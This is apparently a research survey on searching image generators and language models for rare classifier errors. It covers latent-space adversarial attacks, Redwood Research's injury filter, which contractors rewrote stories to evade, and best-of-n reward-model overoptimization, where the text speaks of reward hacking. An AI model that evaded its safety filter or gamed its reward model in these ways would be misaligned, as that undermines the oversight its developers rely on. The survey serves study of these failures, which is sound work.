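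Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, distinguish data deletion from data redaction. Deletion aims to recover the model that would have resulted from training without certain examples, while redaction aims to stop the model from producing certain outputs, even if they were never in the training data. The class-exclusion test needs redaction, but leaving a class out of training only achieves deletion.

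In their example, the data follow a standard bell curve, and the unwanted outputs are those more than 1.5 from the centre, about 13% of the total. Suppose someone deletes all of these and fits a new bell curve to the rest. The new curve is narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.74 if there is plenty of data, but about 4% of its outputs are still unwanted because a bell curve has no sharp edges. Neural networks are much more flexible, but the smoothed score that Aithal and colleagues found is a similar limitation.

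Kong and Chaudhuri's remedy is to continue training the GAN while treating the unwanted outputs as fakes. In one version, a classifier decides which outputs are unwanted. If that classifier were f, or a network with similar faults, this would be a bad way to prepare a class-exclusion test. The extra training would suppress both real 7s and the ordinary 1s that f mistakes for 7s, so the tester would find none of these errors.

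### Separating leaks from errors

The most direct check is to ask people what the hits show. They should not know which class is missing or what f answered, and the hits should be mixed with ordinary outputs of G and real images of c. They should also be allowed to answer "unclear" or "not a digit". This identifies plain 7s and plain 1s, but it can't settle images that people disagree about, and people may overlook a faint texture that puts an image outside the training distribution. Labelling random outputs instead of hits isn't enough when the mistakes are one in a million, because by the 3/n rule, finding no 7s in a thousand outputs only limits leakage to below about 3 in 1,000.

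Using a second classifier takes less effort. Kégl and colleagues used one to check whether their autoencoders had turned symbols into digits while rebuilding them. It told digits from symbols with a 0.2% error rate and still recognised most of the rebuilt symbols as symbols. But a second classifier may agree with f that a hit is a 7 only because both learned the same wrong rule from the same data. It can also produce false positives. The classifier that Deschenaux and colleagues used to find intermediate hair colours picked out some blond people in dim light.

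Comparing each hit with the most similar training images can reveal that G copied a 7 left in the training set. When Deschenaux and colleagues made this comparison, their models trained on only 5,000 images appeared to have memorised some of them. Stopping training when the generator's loss on new images is lowest may not prevent copying. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) found that outputs can move unusually close to the training images while that loss is still falling. The paper's explanation is that models learn finer details later, and these depend more on individual training images. Comparing hits with training images also misses any 7 that G assembled from parts or interpolated, because such a 7 has no close match in the training set.

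Some testers may want to limit z and also reject hits that look improbable as images. One common measure is an autoencoder's reconstruction error on the image, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that this can fail. An autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 also had low error in a region of latent space away from its training data, so one could construct anomalies that would pass this check.

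Diffusion models offer a more promising measure. Aithal and colleagues tracked the model's running estimate of the finished image and found that it usually settled before the end for ordinary samples but kept changing for impossible ones. On the images of shapes, a threshold on this variation removed 95% of the impossible outputs and kept 95% of the rest, enough to reduce the impossible share from 5% to about 0.3%. On the hands, it removed 80% of the impossible outputs and kept 81% of the rest. Guidance also changes the path to the finished image, so a tester who uses it would have to set the threshold again. The measure might discard real errors if f's mistakes tend to lie between classes.

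Finally, the tester can run the same search for a class that G does contain. If a search for 3s finds plenty of images that people read as 3s, the search works, and the panel's answers give a standard for judging the supposed 7s. Booth and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. Their search failed only for trousers, finding no confident hits in a generator trained without them. In a generator trained on all the clothing, it found trousers at an average confidence of 99.9%. This suggests that the method could handle trousers, but it is an easy test, because trousers make up about a tenth of that generator's training images and a rare mistake is much harder to find.

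In a different experiment, the search rarely found GAN images that left the classifier undecided between two digits. As a harder control, they deliberately trained another classifier to be undecided, and the search then succeeded for all ten pairs of digits they tried. A tester could similarly plant a rare fault in a copy of f and see whether the search finds it, though finding one planted fault doesn't guarantee that the search would find others.

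These checks are unnecessary if the generator is a program that draws only the objects on its list. Booth and colleagues also ran the test on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, after removing cubes from the program's list. The classifier was 93.5% confident that one of the resulting scenes contained a cube. When they deleted a shiny red cylinder from the scene, its confidence fell to 29%. The cylinder was certainly not a cube that the program had drawn despite the removal, but the classifier was only about 60% accurate to begin with.

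## Searches through learned image generators

A conditional generator takes a class label and produces only images of that class, so a search for mistakes under the label 3 is a mirror test for 3s. A tester can also use the generator to run a class-exclusion test for 7s, by searching under each of the nine other labels and counting only the images that the classifier labels 7.

Researchers have published searches of this kind since 2018. Except for the runs by Booth and colleagues, these searches are the most similar to the class-exclusion test, but their generators learned from images of every class, which makes leakage more likely. A hit is strong evidence of an error inside the training distribution only if the search kept to typical latent vectors and the classifier had learned from images like those the generator learned from.

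### Searching under a fixed label

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN. Its generator *g* takes a latent vector *z* and a label *y*, and its auxiliary classifier *a* predicts each image's label. Training rewards the generator for images that look real and that *a* classifies as *y*.

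Suppose the goal is to make a classifier f mistake one class, the source, for another, the target. The search draws a random latent vector z⁰, then takes gradient steps on z to reduce

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where

L₀ = −log f(target | g(z, source)),

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0),

L₂ = −log a(source | g(z, source)).

L₀ falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong class. L₁ is zero while all m entries of z stay within ε of their starting values, and grows as any entry moves further away. Song and colleagues included it for variety, since the search might otherwise arrive at the same image every time. L₂ keeps the image in its source class according to a second network, which helps only if that network's mistakes differ from f's. On MNIST, Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero, so the digit searches relied on the generator alone to preserve the label.

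L₁ also keeps the latent vectors roughly typical. The margin ε was 0.1 for the digits. In 128 dimensions, moving every entry by 0.1 could change a length of 11.3 to as little as 10.2 or as much as 12.4, both ordinary lengths. But L₁ only penalizes moves beyond the margin and doesn't prevent them. At a weight of 50, which Song and colleagues used against one digit classifier, exceeding the margin by an average of 0.1 per entry adds 5 to the loss. Raising f's confidence in the target from 0.7% to nearly 100% subtracts about as much, so leaving the margin can sometimes lower the total loss.

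Because a generated image's label cannot be checked against a real image, Song and colleagues asked five crowd workers to classify each image that fooled f, or to say that it belonged to no class. Such an image counted as a success if the majority chose the source class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

### What the success rates measure

The targets were five classifiers with defences against pixel-space attacks. Three were trained on such attacks. The other two had a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) can cause a mistake on a certain share of images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the CelebA task is to label faces as male or female.

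| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of pixel-space attacks | Hits whose source class people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on attacks | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, trained on attacks | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, trained on attacks | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |
| MNIST, weaker certificate | 95.8% | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, stronger certificate | 98.2% | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |

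The 88.8% is the share of images shown to the workers that still looked like their source class. Every one of these images had already fooled f, because the procedure draws a new starting vector after each failed search and tries again until f makes a mistake. The figure therefore measures how well the generator kept its label, and it would be the same if only one search in a thousand had succeeded. The classifier's 94% resistance to pixel-space attacks measures something different, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the classifier is weaker against latent-space attacks.

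The remaining images are leaks, broken images or images that people disagree about. They were most common among the supposed 1s. Workers confirmed only 48.3% of these for one certified classifier and 57.3% for the other, compared with more than 96% of the 8s. A 1 has so few strokes that a small change can turn it into something else, which is a problem for a test that excludes 7s. Some of the majority votes are also doubtful, since all five workers agreed on only about half of the images.

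Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) tested what happens without any search. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, they took random outputs of a conditional digit generator and kept those that the classifier with the stronger certificate appeared to misclassify. People agreed with the generator's label for only 66% of them, so about a third of the apparent mistakes came from the generator. Song and colleagues, who did search, got 88.8% agreement for the same classifier. The generators differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that searching mainly turns up mislabeled images. Perhaps this is because Song and colleagues' search starts from an ordinary output and stays close to it, which usually preserves the label.

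Song and colleagues also gave the confirmed images to other classifiers. The images had all fooled the MNIST network trained on attacks, but a network of the same design with ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and a different kind of network labelled 92.7% correctly. Most of the images were therefore readable digits that the first network had misclassified. They were still harder than ordinary digits, on which both of the other networks were more than 99% accurate.

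It is less clear whether these errors lie inside the training distribution. The classifiers were trained on real images, and the generated ones were visibly different. When workers saw a generated digit beside a real one, they picked out the generated digit 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Song and colleagues attribute the mistakes to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a classifier trains on and those it later receives. They also tried adding a little pixel noise, up to 0.3 on MNIST, chosen to help the attack. The generator can't produce the resulting images, so that version has no bearing on in-distribution errors.

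The mistakes weren't necessarily rare. The digit classifiers misclassified between 1.6% and 4.2% of ordinary test images, so a few dozen random digits would usually include an error. The search is mainly useful for finding unusual confusions, such as a 0 classified as a 1.

### A manifold known by construction

Stutz and colleagues avoided the doubt about learned generators by generating a dataset, FONTS, with a program. The program takes the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifts, shears, scales and rotates each one by random amounts, producing 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers describe each transformation, and a search can change them by gradient ascent while the letter and font stay fixed, so the true label is known.

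Stutz and colleagues trained small image networks on between 250 and 40,000 of these images, with five networks for each training set size. They ran the same experiments on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST, using learned generators called VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN is an autoencoder whose decoder is also trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that a search through the 5s generator would produce only 5s.

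They first examined where ordinary pixel-space attacks end up. For each attacked image in FONTS, they looked for the closest image the program could draw. This was almost always the original letter, and it was about as far from the attacked image as the size of the attack's change. The attack had therefore moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same result on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold by a flat patch through the 50 most similar images.

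If training has brought the loss close to zero at every nearby point on the manifold, moving along the manifold barely changes the loss, so the gradient must point away from the manifold. This argument supports the weaker form of the off-manifold hypothesis, that pixel-space attacks usually leave the manifold. It can't support the stronger form, because it assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes at nearby points on the manifold.

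Stutz and colleagues started from a test image's latent vector and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 0.3. They found images that the network misclassified, though these were significantly harder to find than pixel-space attacks. On FONTS, the changes were small shifts and rotations. With the learned generators, they were changes such as a bolder stroke, an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. The learned generators have a ten-dimensional latent space, so the search could move at most 0.95 from the starting vector, while two random latent vectors are typically about 4.5 apart. The search therefore covered only the area around each test image.

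Their best-known claim is that robustness to these on-manifold attacks is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new examples correctly. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, and it held for other network designs. Training on on-manifold attacks made the networks more accurate on ordinary FONTS images, especially with few training examples.

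In one sense the claim is true by definition, because every mistake inside the distribution adds at least slightly to the test error. But the spheres network had errors that an ordinary test missed. Stutz and colleagues used at most 40,000 training images, so their networks' errors were common enough to measure with an ordinary test. Their results show that more data reduces both kinds of error over that range, but not that on-manifold attacks stop working once the test error is too small to measure.

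Stutz and colleagues also compared test error with robustness to pixel-space attacks and found almost no connection. With ordinary training, more data made the networks more accurate but did not change their robustness. For networks of one simple design, pixel-space attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error. Only networks trained on pixel-space attacks became more robust as they became more accurate, and they needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible, contrary to earlier claims that a trade-off is unavoidable.

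FONTS comes closest to a true in-distribution search because the classifier was trained on the program's output. The program also draws each transformation setting from a fixed range with equal probability. A small doubt remains about settings near the edges of the range, because Stutz and colleagues describe a limit on the final latent vector only for the learned generators. Without a limit, a change of 0.3 could push a letter out of range, since horizontal and vertical shifts run only from −0.2 to 0.2.

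A tester could turn FONTS into a class-exclusion test by deleting one letter from the program's list, but the choice of letter would matter. Rotations go up to 90 degrees in either direction, and an H on its side looks like an I with serifs. If the tester left out I, many of the hits would probably be sideways Hs that a person would misread too.

### When the manifold is only an approximation

Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake on a learned generator's output may not be a mistake on a realistic image. One of their misclassified images of the letter A is too irregular to belong to FONTS, and they concede that most of the faces they found by searching the CelebA generators aren't very realistic.

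Their answer compares generators of different quality. On FONTS, where they had both the true program and a learned imitation of it, training on attacks from the imitation also improved accuracy. On EMNIST, images from the latent-space search were clearly closer to the estimated manifold than those from pixel-space attacks. The benefit of on-manifold training shrank on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, as one would expect if the generators were getting worse. On Fashion-MNIST, it returned when they replaced the generator with simple shifts and rotations. This is good evidence for the general relationship between test error and on-manifold attacks, but it doesn't show that any particular image found by the search is a true on-manifold error, least of all one of the faces.

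They also tried one generator for all classes. Even when each latent coordinate could change by only 0.1, some images changed class, and training on them slightly reduced accuracy. Such changes matter less in a class-exclusion test. If the excluded class is 7, it doesn't matter whether a 3 turns into an 8 during the search, because "7" is the wrong answer for both.

### Retraining the generator or the classifier

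Dunn and colleagues' main method changes the generator rather than the latent vectors. They take a trained conditional GAN and continue training it with an extra reward for images that f misclassifies. This reward conflicts with realism. When they trained a generator from scratch, the gradients for realism and for fooling f came to point in nearly opposite directions. Training for realism first, then using the extra reward in only some of the later steps, reduced the conflict.

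People confirmed the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled the classifier with the stronger certificate. On ImageNet, the method took only 40 training steps to make a generator whose images fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time. When the generator had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, the images were usually much worse. Their Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to about 12.

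The latent vectors here are ordinary random draws, so they would all pass a limit on z. But the generator has changed, and its images come from a new distribution that Dunn and colleagues designed to contain classifier errors. Their definition of success requires only that people recognise the image, even if it looks unrealistic. The method therefore shows that recognisable digits can fool a certified classifier, but gives little evidence about how the classifier behaves inside its training distribution.

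Dunn and colleagues' experiment on defences is more useful for that question. They trained a digit classifier on the output of Song and colleagues' search, running the search again at each of 300 training steps. The attack soon stopped working. They explain that the search's generator stays fixed, so the classifier can learn to be right throughout the part of latent space that the search covers. When they used their own method, which can change the generator after each round of training, the classifier was still wrong on most new images after 30 rounds.

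This is some evidence that the repair of the box networks failed because Madan and colleagues added the networks' mistakes only once. The 300 steps used 64 images each, or 19,200 in total, which is almost as many as the 20,000 in that repair. However, the data and the search methods also differed.

### Evolution without a limit

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched without gradients. They kept a population of latent vectors, combined the best ones, and added random changes for up to 400 generations. Their better scoring rule was

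1 − |p₁ − p₂| + 1 − pₖ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and pₖ is the probability of the class that the generator was told to draw. The score is high when the classifier hesitates between two answers and gives the right one a low probability.

The reported success rates are 35% on MNIST, where classifier accuracy was above 99%, and 75% on CIFAR-10, where it was 94.4%. These rates are shares of all the images the search produced. An evolving population fills up with relatives of its most successful members, so the rates depend on how long the search continues after its first success and don't estimate how common mistakes are. With the same number of tries, a simpler local search found 410,017 misclassified digits and the evolutionary search found 523,273.

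The counts do differ greatly between classes. With the same effort for each digit, the search found 108,399 misclassified 3s but 1,698 misclassified 9s. The classifier labeled most of those 3s as 9s. It gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence for 22,976 of them, so many of the errors were far from a tie between two classes.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh describe no limit on the latent vectors. Their search starts with Gaussian entries, and each mutation uses a random number with a standard deviation of 1. If mutations add to an entry's current value, as they usually do, ten of them raise its standard deviation from 1 to about 3.3, unless selection limits the increase. Many of the hits could come from vectors that the generator would almost never receive. They state that people could classify all the images correctly, but describe no test with human raters. This claim needs checking, because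 Song and colleagues' raters rejected about one hit in seven on MNIST even though that search stayed close to random draws. The classifiers were trained on real images, so the hits are weak evidence of in-distribution errors.

### Hidden pixel attacks in guided diffusion

Small steps in a GAN's latent space can spoil the image, and *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) argues that Song and colleagues' search often produced unrecognisable images. The original human checks suggest a milder problem. In the worst dataset, about one in six of the search's hits failed the check, though the rate was much higher for the digit 1. Diffusion models make better images, but *NatADiff* points out a different danger.

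*AdvDiff* guides a diffusion model with one signal that pulls the image towards its true class and another, the gradient of the classifier under attack, that pulls it towards a wrong class. Collins and colleagues compared images generated with and without the attack signal and found hardly any visible difference. The attack signal had added a faint pattern like those that pixel-space attacks produce. They argue that such patterns exist very close to almost every natural image, so adding one is the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong while keeping the image plausible under the diffusion model.

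In a class-exclusion test that uses guidance, a hit might be a flawless picture of a wall socket that the classifier labels a face only because of an invisible pattern. Weak guidance may not prevent this. It keeps the image inside the generator's distribution, but such a pattern may be absent from the photographs used to train the classifier. To check, the tester can generate the image again from the same noise without guidance. If the two pictures look identical and only the guided one is misclassified, the search has probably found a pixel-space attack.

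*NatADiff* tries to avoid these patterns. It gives the classifier an estimate of the finished image, as Vaeth and colleagues did, and averages the classifier's scores over rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies, which weakens any fragile pattern. It also repeats some of the denoising steps so that the model can repair damage. These changes alone didn't lead to convincing mistakes, so Collins and colleagues added "adversarial boundary guidance", which replaces the model's estimate of the noise in the image with

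e + ω(1 − μ)v + μρw.

Here e is the estimate without a prompt, v is the change in the estimate when the prompt names the true class, and w is the change when it names both classes. The settings ω and ρ control how strongly these changes are applied. As μ rises from 0 to 1, the image moves from the true class towards a mixture of the two classes. In one example, the true class is "tiger" and the wrong answer is "toilet paper".

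The idea comes from unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Many contain something that usually appears with the wrong class, and a classifier may rely on such cues instead of the object itself. Collins and colleagues report that their images fool the targeted classifier about as often as those from the best earlier methods, fool other classifiers much more often, and are statistically closer to real misclassified photographs.

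The boundary guidance would invalidate a class-exclusion test because it deliberately adds parts of the class that the generator is supposed to lack. If a picture shows a tiger and something like a toilet roll, the label "toilet paper" is at least partly right. The generator was also Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model, whereas the classifiers were trained on ImageNet. The results are therefore better evidence about how classifiers use context than about errors inside their training distribution.

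### Mapping the regions that fool a classifier

A search that stops at its first success says nothing about the size or shape of the error set. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, published in October 2026, try to map the whole set of latent vectors that a classifier gets wrong. Their method, ATLAS, needs only the classifier's output scores. For each vector, it subtracts the highest score of any other class from the score of the target class, so a positive result is a hit. It then repeats four steps:

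1. Fit a statistical model that predicts this difference, and its own uncertainty, throughout the latent space.
2. Correct the predictions with a second model, trained on the first one's errors on a separate random sample.
3. Choose a few small regions, some at the predicted edge of the set of hits and some inside it.
4. Try new latent vectors in those regions and add the results to the data.

Gibson and colleagues tested ATLAS on conditional generators for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each classifier, they chose 20 pairs of source and target classes and allowed 650 tries per pair. They also tried 650 random vectors per pair as a baseline, which most of the earlier searches lack.

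| Classifier | Average hits from 650 random vectors | Average hits from 650 ATLAS tries |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 | 174.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on pixel-space attacks | 10.9 | 203.4 |
| ImageNet | 18.9 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet, trained on pixel-space attacks | 15.3 | 115.1 |

Other searches often found more hits than ATLAS. One of them found more for every classifier, but its hits were tightly clustered. ATLAS spread its hits more evenly, which helps in learning where a classifier fails but matters less for showing that it can fail.

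The random baseline suggests that most of these errors weren't rare. On CIFAR-10, it had 5.2 hits in 650, or 0.8% for one wrong answer. If the chosen pairs are representative, the nine possible wrong answers together give an error rate of about 7%, close to the classifier's 6.35% on ordinary test images. The same calculation for MNIST gives 1.7%, against an ordinary error rate of about 1%. Random sampling would therefore expose these weaknesses without a search, as it would for the rendered objects. Training on pixel-space attacks didn't remove them. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained that way had more hits than the ordinary one, though its design was also different.

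Gibson and colleagues keep the latent vectors inside a box centred on the average vector. Whether a random point in the box is typical depends on the box's width. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 generators have 32 latent entries, so a Gaussian vector has a typical length of about 5.7. A random point in a box that extends two standard deviations each way has a length of about 6.5, which is not unusual for a Gaussian vector. If the box extends three, the length is about 9.8, and fewer than one Gaussian draw in ten million is that long. A vector can therefore be far outside the typical set without any extreme entry, because many of its entries are fairly large. The classifiers learned from real images, so even an error found at a typical latent vector is only approximately in their training distribution.

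Gibson and colleagues tested ATLAS's maps on mathematical functions with known answers. The target region filled 5% of the space. In 100 dimensions, the maps covered 19% to 41% of that region, depending on the function, and 39% to 47% of what they marked as inside it was actually outside. They were still better overall than the maps from two competing methods. But a region that fills 5% of the space is easy to hit by chance. For errors with a probability of one in a million, the first few hundred tries would almost certainly contain no hits, and ATLAS would have to guide its search using only the scores of correctly classified images.

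Even an incomplete map of the errors can reveal what they have in common. When the source was "stingray" and the target "great white shark", every image that Gibson and colleagues recovered showed open ocean, which suggests that the classifier relies on the water more than on the shark. When the target was "goldfish", some images contained petals or feathers where a goldfish might have fins. A person could fairly easily confirm that an image shows a stingray and no shark, but it is harder to say what the images with petals show, or whether the classifier's training data contained anything like them.

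## Evidence from text classifiers and reward models

A language model is also a generator. It produces a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Developers often pair it with a learned judge, a second model that scores responses so that a program can block bad ones or pick the best. Searching for responses that the judge scores wrongly is much like searching an image generator, except that the search varies the random draws of tokens instead of the latent vector.

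### An injury classifier for stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a text generator and a classifier that filters its output, both built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The generator, trained on fan fiction, takes three sentences of a story and writes the next one. The classifier has to block any continuation that introduces a new injury, meaning anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. When the classifier blocks a continuation, the generator produces another, up to 100 times.

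About 2.4% of the unfiltered continuations described an injury. Ziegler and colleagues blocked every continuation that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to describe one. This threshold also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but human raters liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. In a test on 100,033 new samples, the first version of the classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries. An estimated 0.003% of filtered continuations still described an injury, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.007%.

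At that rate, someone would have to read roughly 30,000 filtered continuations to find one failure by chance, which would take more than 80 hours at ten seconds each. Contractors trying to fool the classifier needed an average of 13 minutes per success. They started from a text that described an injury and rewrote it until the classifier let it through, using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The tool explains only a little of the difference between their speed and that of reading at random, because contractors without it needed 20 minutes. Against the final classifier, contractors needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without.

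The contractors could rewrite both the story and its continuation as they liked, and Ziegler and colleagues describe the results as out-of-distribution. In about an hour, one researcher used the tool to write a continuation in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, "though not before suggesting the use of camouflaged ships" and other military measures. That sentence has 34 words, but the procedure that defined the distribution cut every continuation off at 32 tokens, so the sentence is outside the distribution's support.

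The misses in the ordinary test are better evidence about errors inside the distribution. Four versions of the classifier produced only four different misses in total, and the researchers judged only one, a passing mention of a character who had died, to be clearly an injury. The others were arguable, such as a remark that someone hadn't looked well the last time the speaker saw him. They were hard cases, like most of the mistakes that the latent-space search found on Squiggles.

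### What adversarial training changed

Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier on 1,492 examples that contractors had written by hand, 12,514 paraphrases of such examples by a language model, and 4,904 rewrites made with the tool. Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures tended to describe milder or less direct injuries.

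On ordinary samples, the final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries, as many as the first. Its estimated failure rate was 0.002%, compared with 0.003% for the first classifier, but the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said that, in hindsight, it wasn't surprising that reliability on the normal distribution had not improved.

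The team also tried to automate the attack by training a language model to write texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The texts lacked variety, and the disagreements were often false alarms on harmless text rather than the missed injuries the team wanted. In a class-exclusion test that leaves out injuries, those false alarms would count as successful attacks.

### Selecting the best of n responses

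A reward model is trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. It gives each response a score, and it makes an error when it scores the worse response higher. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n search selects from responses the language model wrote, so it never leaves the generator's support. It also can't move far from typical responses. If some kind of response has probability q, the chance that at least one of n draws is of that kind is at most nq, so best-of-1,000 can make it at most a thousand times as common.

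The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution. It is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. If no two responses tie, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be the share of the language model's responses that score below the selected one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n.

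For n = 1,000, the divergence is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For n = 60,000, it is about 10 nats, so taking sixty times as many samples adds only about 4 nats.

### How true quality changes as n grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how using an imperfect judge to select responses affects their quality. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then selected responses by proxy score and checked the gold score of each selected response.

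The average gold score first rose with n and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy and R is zero for an unselected response. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the score is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after experiments with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. The decline is slow. If a proxy gave its best results at n = 150, the formula implies that its selections would be no better than random responses only once n reached about 26 million. Larger proxies and more training data both improved the results.

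One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy selecting the answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

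Scores on single questions are noisier than the average, so the scores here don't follow the smooth curve. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. This shows a weakness of the experiment, which defines "true quality" as agreement with a larger model that also makes mistakes.

Simple independent noise in the proxy score can't fully explain why quality fell in the experiments. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score and the noise both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it still rises. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, it rises half as fast. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on responses outside the proxy's training distribution, and *From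 Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the same idea.

It is debatable whether best-of-n takes the proxies outside their training distribution. They were trained on pairs of responses that the language model itself had written. The 90,000 comparisons included up to 180,000 responses, of which about 180 would rank in the top thousandth for their prompts and about six in the top 30,000th. As in Byrnes's puzzle, though with less extreme numbers, the generator can produce such responses, and the training set probably contained a few, but too few to teach the proxy much. Best-of-n therefore closely resembles a search for in-distribution errors. Gao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning, but that method retrains the language model to earn higher scores. This creates a new distribution, as Dunn and colleagues did by retraining their image generator.

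Newer work still finds the problem, usually under the name reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n suffers from it when n is large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that most search-based methods assume the judge's reward is exact. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, ordinary best-of-n showed the familiar rise and fall in quality as n grew, but quality kept improving with n when a penalty was added for responses that are unusual for the reward model. This supports the view that the harmful errors lie among unusual responses, though the paper also warns that too strict a penalty rejects unusual responses that are really better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6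 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

### Estimating errors too rare to sample

Best-of-n is still random sampling, so it will usually miss errors much rarer than one in n. A random sample with no errors gives only an upper limit on how common they are, so several groups have tried to estimate these small probabilities directly.

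Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating how often a random input makes a language model rank a particular token first. They used small models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

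Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. For example, the chance of 20 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.95 in a million. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives 20 heads in about 122 of every 1,000 runs. Weighting each of those successes by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 in a million, gives an estimate for the fair coin of 122 × 7.8 / 1,000, or about 0.95 in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find suitable input distributions. One version changes the probability of each token independently, and the other accounts for interactions between tokens.

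Importance sampling fails if it never finds an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random makes the probability of that hash easy to estimate. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. The better of its two versions records the model's internal values just before the output layer and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

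The table converts their average squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every target | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined records | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 7.5 |
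| Importance sampling, tokens together | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Even these figures make the methods look better than they would in practice, because they include a correction fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester wouldn't know those probabilities. They also report that importance sampling often estimates zero for the rarest targets, while recombining records tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

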